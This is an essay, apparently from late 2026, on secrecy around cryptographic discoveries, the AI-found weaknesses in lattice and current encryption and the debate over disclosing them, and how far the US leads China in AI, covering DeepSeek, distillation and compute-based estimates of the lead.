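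Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced RSA the following year. GCHQ did not reveal its own earlier invention until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. It had made little use of the invention, partly because the calculations were slow on 1970s computers, while American companies built an industry on the academics' version. A method of protecting messages is more useful when more people use it, so it is hard to see what Britain gained from most of those years of secrecy.

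| Discovery | Made in secret | Outsiders published it | Secret-holders confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976, after 6 years | 1997, after almost 28 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977, after about 4 years | 1997, after 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990, after 16 years | 1994, after 20 years |

The table lists only secrets that eventually came out. Agencies may have kept others for longer, so it probably understates how long such secrets last.

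### The secrecy orders of 1977–78

The NSA had no such control over university researchers. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that scientists who presented work on cryptography at international meetings might be breaking arms export law. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Rivest and his colleagues stopped mailing copies of their RSA paper while lawyers considered the matter, and resumed that December. Hellman presented two students' work himself at a conference in October, because a tenured professor was better placed to face a court case.

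In April 1978 the Patent Office issued two secrecy orders at the NSA's request. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had designed in Seattle. Anyone who broke the orders by describing the inventions could go to prison for two years. Davida's university protested, newspapers covered both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

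These orders lasted about two months and six months. Cocks and the IBM designers worked for organisations that had agreed to secrecy, but Davida and Nicolai had made no such agreement and could complain in public. In 1981 an advisory group recommended that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publishing them, and some did. AI companies' 2026 arrangement with the government resembles this voluntary review more than a secrecy order.

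### The lattice papers of November 30, 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models began to find new attacks on ciphers that specialists had studied for years. On July 28 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered, in a few hours on one server, keys that could forge signatures in a small test version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked the same system with a different mathematical method. Mythos also improved on an attack that had been the best since 2013 against a weakened version of AES, the successor to DES. Neither result threatened any system in use.

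HAWK was a candidate for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods that should resist quantum computers. These computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary ones. A large enough one could find the primes behind an RSA key, but nobody has built one that large. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, has already issued replacements for RSA and similar methods. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

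A typical lattice problem starts from the equation

b = As + e (mod q)

where A is a public table of numbers, s is the secret, e is a list of small random errors and q is a fixed number at which the arithmetic wraps round. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, the known methods take far too long. To keep keys small, ML-KEM and ML-DSA build the table A from a repeating pattern. Cryptographers call these lattices "structured" and had long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern.

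An unreleased Claude model found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Anthropic privately shared the results with several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published four papers on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers launched on November 29, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group explained that the attack needs a quantum computer and is "asymptotic", meaning its advantage appears only as keys grow very large.

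An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If the old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a lattice of n dimensions and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³), then at n = 1,024 the old attack needs about 2³⁰⁷ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new one is far slower. At n = 8,192 the new one is faster, and its advantage grows as n increases. ML-KEM's lattices have between 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of CIRG, said the real attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

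The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern and need larger keys. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon and asked NIST to standardise more alternatives.

Anthropic's two weeks of secrecy went badly. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were withholding cryptographic discoveries, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's main paper, posted a hash of its title. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title. A title is short enough that people can guess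 it and check each guess against the hash, and Hoskinson had not added random characters to prevent this. Hours before the papers came out, two Democratic members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

The rumours worried cryptocurrency investors most visibly. Anyone who can forge a cryptocurrency owner's signature can spend that owner's coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, posted that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, hoping to calm the market. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. The title came from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company and thought the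 papers had scared people for no reason. Two of Ethereum's leading researchers took the papers more seriously. Justin Drake urged other cryptocurrencies to avoid lattice-based signatures, and Vitalik Buterin asked for alternatives to lattices as a backup.

Mumtaz was right about the papers' practical effect, but the papers did not cover everything the companies had found.

### The government warnings of December 2

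On December 2 the NSA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Their joint statement did not name the systems. They called the companies' models "super intelligence", or SI, and expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. At first reporters could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. A US official said it concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

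In its own announcement, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The joint statement, which the NSA had also signed, concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if an attack needs another year of work, or if it takes so much computing power for each key that a foreign government might use it only on a few valuable targets.

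The two announcements also had different audiences. The NSA addressed the operators of classified and military networks, who have to protect some secrets for decades. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A decryption method that works in 2028 is a serious problem for a diplomatic cable that must stay secret until 2050, but much less of a problem for someone shopping online.

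The NSA told those operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance lists methods to find and remove, including some widely used for websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and none is currently approved for US national security systems. It suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

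Outsiders looked for clues in this advice. Experts who spoke to the Wall Street Journal pointed to 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a common alternative to RSA. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, one such method. This does not prove that P-256 was affected, since a quantum computer would threaten it anyway. But an attacker can use any useful advice about what to replace first to work out where to look. A foreign cryptographer in 2026 could work from a list of published recommendations instead of the missing papers that led Flyorov to his conclusion about the atomic bomb.

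Eight companies publicly supported the government's call the same day. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Several sell cloud services and could gain customers from a hurried upgrade, though they also have to pay to upgrade their own systems.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to finish their most urgent upgrades by January 1, 2031, its existing deadline. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" and related to algorithms in current use. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people need not worry about their bank accounts, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

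Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because neither he nor his agency sells AI. But the NSA had briefed the NCSC, so the British may have relied partly on the American assessment. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, which has its own reasons to keep a codebreaking method secret. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, as one would expect if its experts thought the danger was real but some way off.

### The companies' statement of December 5

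Three days after the American warnings, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about the discoveries. The two companies rarely speak together. Between them, the statements of that week disclosed that:

- researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses in recent months, while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
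- they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers;
- both companies had promptly told the US government and had consulted it about what to publish and when.

The companies and governments withheld:

- which encryption methods have the weaknesses;
- how the attacks work and how much computing power they need;
- when exactly each company made its discovery;
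- any proof or demonstration that an outsider could check.

The evidence that the weaknesses exist is still fairly good. Two fierce competitors agree that they do, as do the American and British governments. Both companies also moved up the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that suggests they believe their own findings. It is much less clear how serious the weaknesses are. In July Anthropic had demonstrated its result on HAWK by recovering keys from public challenges. A similar demonstration on a full-strength system would convince everyone, but the companies may not be able to give one yet.

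According to a Turkish news summary, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, Axios reported that AI companies had told the government they could not yet break current encryption but might be close to doing so if they used enough computing power. Axios also reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more extensively than the public knew, and sometimes slowing their development.

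### Whether to stop the research

The NSA reportedly asked companies to suspend their research on breaking encryption. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and Axios reported that it had also asked Google. The NSA did not immediately comment, and Axios did not know which companies had complied.

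The joint statement did not mention the request, but it argued against stopping. The companies wrote that testing a model's codebreaking before release shows what it can do, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The news agency AFP took this to mean they were continuing their tests. However, the companies said they were adding safeguards to stop even their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption, so they may have restricted some of the work while defending the rest.

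The statement cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) by Shafi Goldwasser, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she distinguishes cautious disclosure from slowing discovery. She doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematics, and thinks that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on it.

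Her argument is strongest for the post-quantum standards. Organisations are about to spend years installing them, and finding a weakness now would save many from doing the work twice. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point in July, writing that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

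The argument is weaker for the older methods. Governments have already told everyone to replace them, so a further attack on RSA would change little in that advice, except perhaps how fast to move. It would also give the company that found it something worth stealing. A pause limited to the older methods would harm defenders much less than a general one. It is unclear from public reports which kind the NSA requested.

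The NSA's motives are hard to judge from outside. It may have wanted to protect American systems until their owners could upgrade them. Its public warning supports this, because foreign governments can follow the same advice and become harder to spy on. But an upgrade protects only new messages. If the NSA has stored foreign messages encrypted with the older methods, a working attack would still let it read them. So it could urge everyone to upgrade while hoping to be the only agency with the attack.

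### Delay or publication

The case for delay is that replacing encryption takes a long time. A company can often fix a software flaw in days, but an organisation changing its encryption has to find every program and device that uses the old method, and some of them need new hardware. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on those systems, and until 2035 for most of the rest. If the companies published a working attack now, criminals could use it on anyone who had not finished switching.

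Supporters of publication point out that secrecy also removes the usual checks. Outside experts could tell within hours that the lattice papers were harmless in practice, because they could read them. Nobody can check the later findings this way, so a hospital or a small bank has to decide how urgently to spend money based on a few sentences. CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, how much effort they had made and which systems had resisted attack. Companies could publish much of that without helping an attacker, and everyone would learn which methods deserve more trust.

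Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, blames the November panic mostly on people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, blames Anthropic for keeping a theoretical result secret for weeks. Glazer has the better case about the lattice papers, since the attack was useless in practice and rumours did more harm in those two weeks than early publication could have done. But Anthropic needed some time to check whether anyone could turn the result into a practical attack, and it could not know the answer in advance.

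As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the December findings include a weakness but withheld the method. The announcement gives both defenders and rivals a reason to hurry. The companies could make their account easier to check later by publishing hashes of their full results, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos found.

The compromise works only if defenders finish before somebody else finds the method. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two laboratories found the weaknesses separately. They have not said how much time passed between the discoveries, but both came in "recent months", whereas outsiders took four to sixteen years to catch up with GCHQ and IBM. The attacks on HAWK in July, by two teams using different companies' models, fit the same pattern.

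Simple arithmetic suggests why such a secret might not last. If n groups are looking for a weakness and each has a chance p of finding it in any month, the probability that none of them has found it after m months is

(1 − p)^(nm)

If p is 5%, the chance that nobody has found anything after a year is 54% with one group and about 5% with five. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the groups work independently. In fact, OpenAI and Anthropic train similar models on similar mathematics, so they are more likely to find the same thing at about the same time.

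A Chinese laboratory with weaker models and fewer chips might need considerably longer than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would only have to reach the level at which their models found the weaknesses in 2026, not match the best American models of the day. A government that found such weaknesses first would have good reason to keep them secret, so American officials could not safely assume from China's silence that they were still ahead. Even a two-year lead would end long before the American deadline of 2035.

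## How far the United States leads China, and what the lead is used to argue

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that solved mathematics problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value in one day. American developers soon cited R1 in requests to their government. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. Amodei wanted to give up some of that lead to work on safety, while President Trump thought the United States could not risk doing so.

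### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the best-known model of this kind, four months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, using a program that rewarded correct answers. Anyone could download R1 and build on it, but DeepSeek did not release the training data, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

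DeepSeek published its own test results for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics competition for school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much worse on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from mainland China. Outsiders could check R1's scores because DeepSeek had released the model.

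The most widely repeated figure was that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. It came from the company's report on V3, which the technology newsletter Stratechery quotes. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This sum covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, a figure DeepSeek first gave in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither sum includes salaries or the price of the chips. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published days after R1 came out, cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1 billion.

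Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors thought developers might now need fewer chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling", since developers who can train a model more cheaply usually spend the savings on a better one. Developers' spending on computing has since proved him right.

### Chip controls or fewer rules

Amodei wrote mainly to defend American export controls, which since 2022 had stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. Some people thought R1 showed that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's saving was ordinary. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he thought the real saving was no bigger. He judged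 V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The difference this time, he wrote, was that the first company to show the expected saving was Chinese.

Amodei then argued that AI could give a country a decisive advantage. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, it might take "a commanding lead on the global stage", because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might take such a lead, since AI that helps build better AI could make a temporary lead last. Amodei supported his argument about costs with numbers that other developers could compare with their own. He gave much less support for his claim that China would pull ahead if the two countries started out equal, mentioning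 only its industrial base, strategic advantages and likely priorities.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion that week, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by making engineers use chips more efficiently. R1 is weak evidence for either view. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the controls had not yet had their full effect. A statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is better evidence because he had no reason to help American officials defend their policy. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

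Anthropic made the argument again in December 2025, when Chhabra told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

In March 2025, OpenAI cited DeepSeek's R1 model in a submission asking the White House for policy changes. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models but showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He asked the government to protect developers from state AI laws, let them train on copyrighted work, stop capping how many chips friendly countries could buy, and coordinate a worldwide ban on Chinese AI equipment. Fortune (2025) noted how often the proposals mentioned China. The request about state laws had little to do with R1, because the 781 state bills that Lehane counted were still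 only proposals and could not have held American developers back while DeepSeek caught up.

### How researchers estimate the lead

Scores on a single test are a poor measure of a lead because they bunch together as good models approach 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long it takes a Chinese model to match a score first reached by an American one. Epoch has found an average gap of seven months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

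The best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so seven months of progress is about eight points. But the score rises in jumps. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, according to *The Epoch Brief*, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate. The measured lead can therefore depend a good deal on the week it is measured.

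Epoch dates models by their public release, so it probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which makes the lead about nine months. Amodei's January 2025 figure of seven to ten months was a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the lead has changed little since. There is little sign of the narrowing that OpenAI reported.

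The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, started from chips instead. It estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. In the simplest version of such a calculation, a laboratory with C times as much computing power as its rival is ahead by

L = 12 × log C / log g

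months, where g is the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. IFP's answer is 13 months. With C at 16, that implies a g of about 13, slightly more than the tenfold growth Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024.

The measured lead is only about half as long, and IFP attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories gain a little more than that by staying close behind. They can buy the same training materials for much less once these are a few months old, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. The newsletter calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding just behind the leader.

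Thirteen months is thus an estimate of what the lead would be if nobody could follow, and it depends on how one counts the chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, which gives about ten months in the formula above.

The method also assumes that most progress comes from computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. A laboratory with few chips can catch up quickly if it is behind because it lacks a better algorithm. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research,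 since researchers need chips to find better algorithms. A law that limited only the size of training runs would miss much of the progress he describes. Only the companies know these numbers, so it helps when they publish them, but outsiders still have to take them on trust.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A model can do well on a test because it has seen the questions. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that reworded questions could have remained. American developers have the same problem. An average score can also hide a rival's strengths. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. This skill matters more than most because it helps with both cyberattacks and building the next model.

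People who think China is catching up often point to advantages that no benchmark measures. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines several of them:

- Talent: some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.
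- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power stations cannot make up for missing chips.
- Data: Chinese surveillance produces a great deal of raw data, but developers now spend much of their computing power on later stages of training, which need specialised material. Chinese companies still buy some of that material from abroad.

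Qian concludes that none of these would let China overtake the United States during the months that a slowdown might last. That seems right, but over a decade, electricity and engineers could matter much more, especially if China learns to make better chips.

### The distillation accusations

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

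DeepSeek had shown publicly how well distillation can work. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training six smaller models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared mostly with its own larger models. The small models became much better at reasoning. Distilling one's own model is uncontroversial. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but that is a contract term, and distillation is not in itself illegal.

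Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February it reported that Chinese companies had collected Claude's answers in about 16 million exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk cites these figures as evidence that Chinese developers rely on American models most for coding. But only Anthropic can see its logs, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a Chinese model learned from them.

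In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both views are consistent with IFP's estimate that distillation may have halved the lead, but that Chinese laboratories would still be only about a year behind without it.

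American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. But a programmer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and many of the commands Claude runs. A Chinese laboratory can test that code and train its own models on whatever works. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market in which resellers provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

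If the new defences work, the measured lead should start to grow towards thirteen months, which would be a good test of IFP's estimate.

### A lead as time to spend

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can take the first step alone but may need the government's help with the second, because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

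Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. But he says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which is seven to nine months. By that rule, they could not wait a full year unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. This may be why he wants both tight export controls and an agreement with China. Chinese officials have reason to dislike that combination, because the controls are meant to keep China behind.

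In November Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would use up less of the lead than most people expect. The usual assumption is that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed, so that each month of American delay would cost a month of lead. But Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models and methods to learn from. Suppose the lead would be L months if nobody could follow, and Chinese laboratories always recover a share d of it. If American companies delay by m months, the lead that remains is

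G = (1 − d)(L − m)

If L is 13 and d is one half, the lead starts at 6.5 months. A six-month delay reduces it to 3.5 months, whereas the usual assumption would leave only half a month. This rough argument depends on Chinese laboratories recovering a fixed share of the gap. If following closely instead saves them 6.5 months however large the gap is, the delay does use up nearly all of the lead. Nobody has good evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth, because the American companies have never slowed down for long enough to find out.

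How much of their lead the companies would lose also depends on how they slow down. If they gave up half their computing power, the earlier formula suggests that they would lose a little over three of the thirteen months, because each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last. If they held finished models back from the public for longer, they might lose nothing, since Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for something to copy. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second approach would not slow the growth of AI's abilities. The companies would keep building stronger models internally, which are the models many of their own employees fear.

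Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow down because its real advantage is its chips. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and use more AI in its economy and armed forces. He considers whether China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart, and whether export controls might fail. If they failed during a slowdown, the United States could not recover the time it had given up.

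### A lead as a reason not to slow down

The day after Amodei's September essay, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked the president whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed about the race but also wanted "some guardrails".

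Trump had used the American lead over China in the same way that spring, when he postponed an executive order on testing AI models because it "could have been a blocker" to that lead, according to The Washington Times (2026). Newsday reported that the voluntary version he signed on June 2 gave the government up to a month to examine a model before release.

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text and explains that he wanted to improve the technology's image. In one poll 71% of Americans preferred stricter rules for AI. Until Congress or the president adopts a new definition, "Super Intelligence" covers everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including software that recommends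 films, so China also has superintelligence by that definition. The change also makes official warnings harder to interpret, because an agency that writes "superintelligence" could mean either a system that far exceeds people or an ordinary program.

The order does not mention China, but Trump did when he signed it. He said "You're going to have a winner and a loser" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The same day, he and the leaders of six companies, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire independent auditors and have a board committee at each company oversee the process, but they did not promise to slow down.

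David Sacks wrote that AI companies needed nobody's permission to hold back and could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence if they did not want it, according to the Associated Press. Companies can choose to wait, as Anthropic did when it later delayed a training run by six weeks on its own. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. Companies that agree to wait together may break competition law, though the administration Sacks worked for could have offered them legal protection.

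Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that in practice they always want a larger lead, because they are afraid of losing and benchmarks cannot settle that fear. Two examples support this. In March 2025 OpenAI argued for fewer rules because the lead was small and shrinking. In September 2026 Trump argued against a slowdown because the United States was ahead and should stay there. If people argue against regulation whether the lead is small or comfortable, measuring it more accurately will not change their minds. Politicians could answer Qian's criticism by saying in advance how many months ahead the United States would need to be before slowing down.

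The criticism applies less to Amodei, because under his rule any lead allows some delay. But he also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", and the quickest way to enlarge it is to build faster.

### What Chinese officials and developers say

Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to recognise its gaps in AI and become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He was stating an ambition for a country that was behind. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements, much as they did with Japan's Fifth Generation project. The ambition also has a military side. China's 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentised" forms.

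Chinese officials also present their country as an opponent of monopoly in AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. A country that is behind has much to gain from rules that spread the technology, but the proposal may still be sincere.

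The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This is partly fair, since Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. But he also asked for limits on his own company and its American competitors, and those limits would hardly help the United States gain a monopoly.

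Many Chinese developers give their models away. Liang told 36Kr that keeping a model closed offers only temporary protection, because others will catch up. He said a company loses little by publishing and earns respect, which helps it attract good engineers. Alibaba also has a commercial reason, since a popular free model can bring customers to its cloud computing business. A company that is short of chips can reach far more users if they run the model on their own machines. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American.

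Open release also answers part of an American objection. Lehane warned that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over its users' data. That concern applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app, but a company that runs R1 on its own computers sends DeepSeek no user data. He also feared that the Chinese government could make DeepSeek build hidden flaws into its models, and downloading a model does not remove that risk.

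A government that expected a particular model to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let anyone download it. The Chinese government seems to worry more about its researchers revealing what they know. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the advice was not a formal ban. CTV News noted that Liang has largely stayed out of public view since R1's release. Yet DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of how it trained R1.

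When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Soon afterwards, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The hotline may still go ahead despite this, because either government could use it to report an accident without revealing how good its models are.

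## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

The best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That lead could be decisive only if the United States could use it to do something that China could neither copy nor counter in time. AI could let a country outgrow all the others, but only if its growth kept accelerating or its rivals could not copy what it did. A decisive military advantage would require defeating a rival that has nuclear weapons, and most ways of doing that need a great deal of new hardware, which would take years to build.

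### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets it grow 20% a year while everyone else grows 3%. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

R = (1/3) × (1.20/1.03)^t

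It reaches half of world output (R = 1) after about seven years and three-quarters (R = 3) after about 14.

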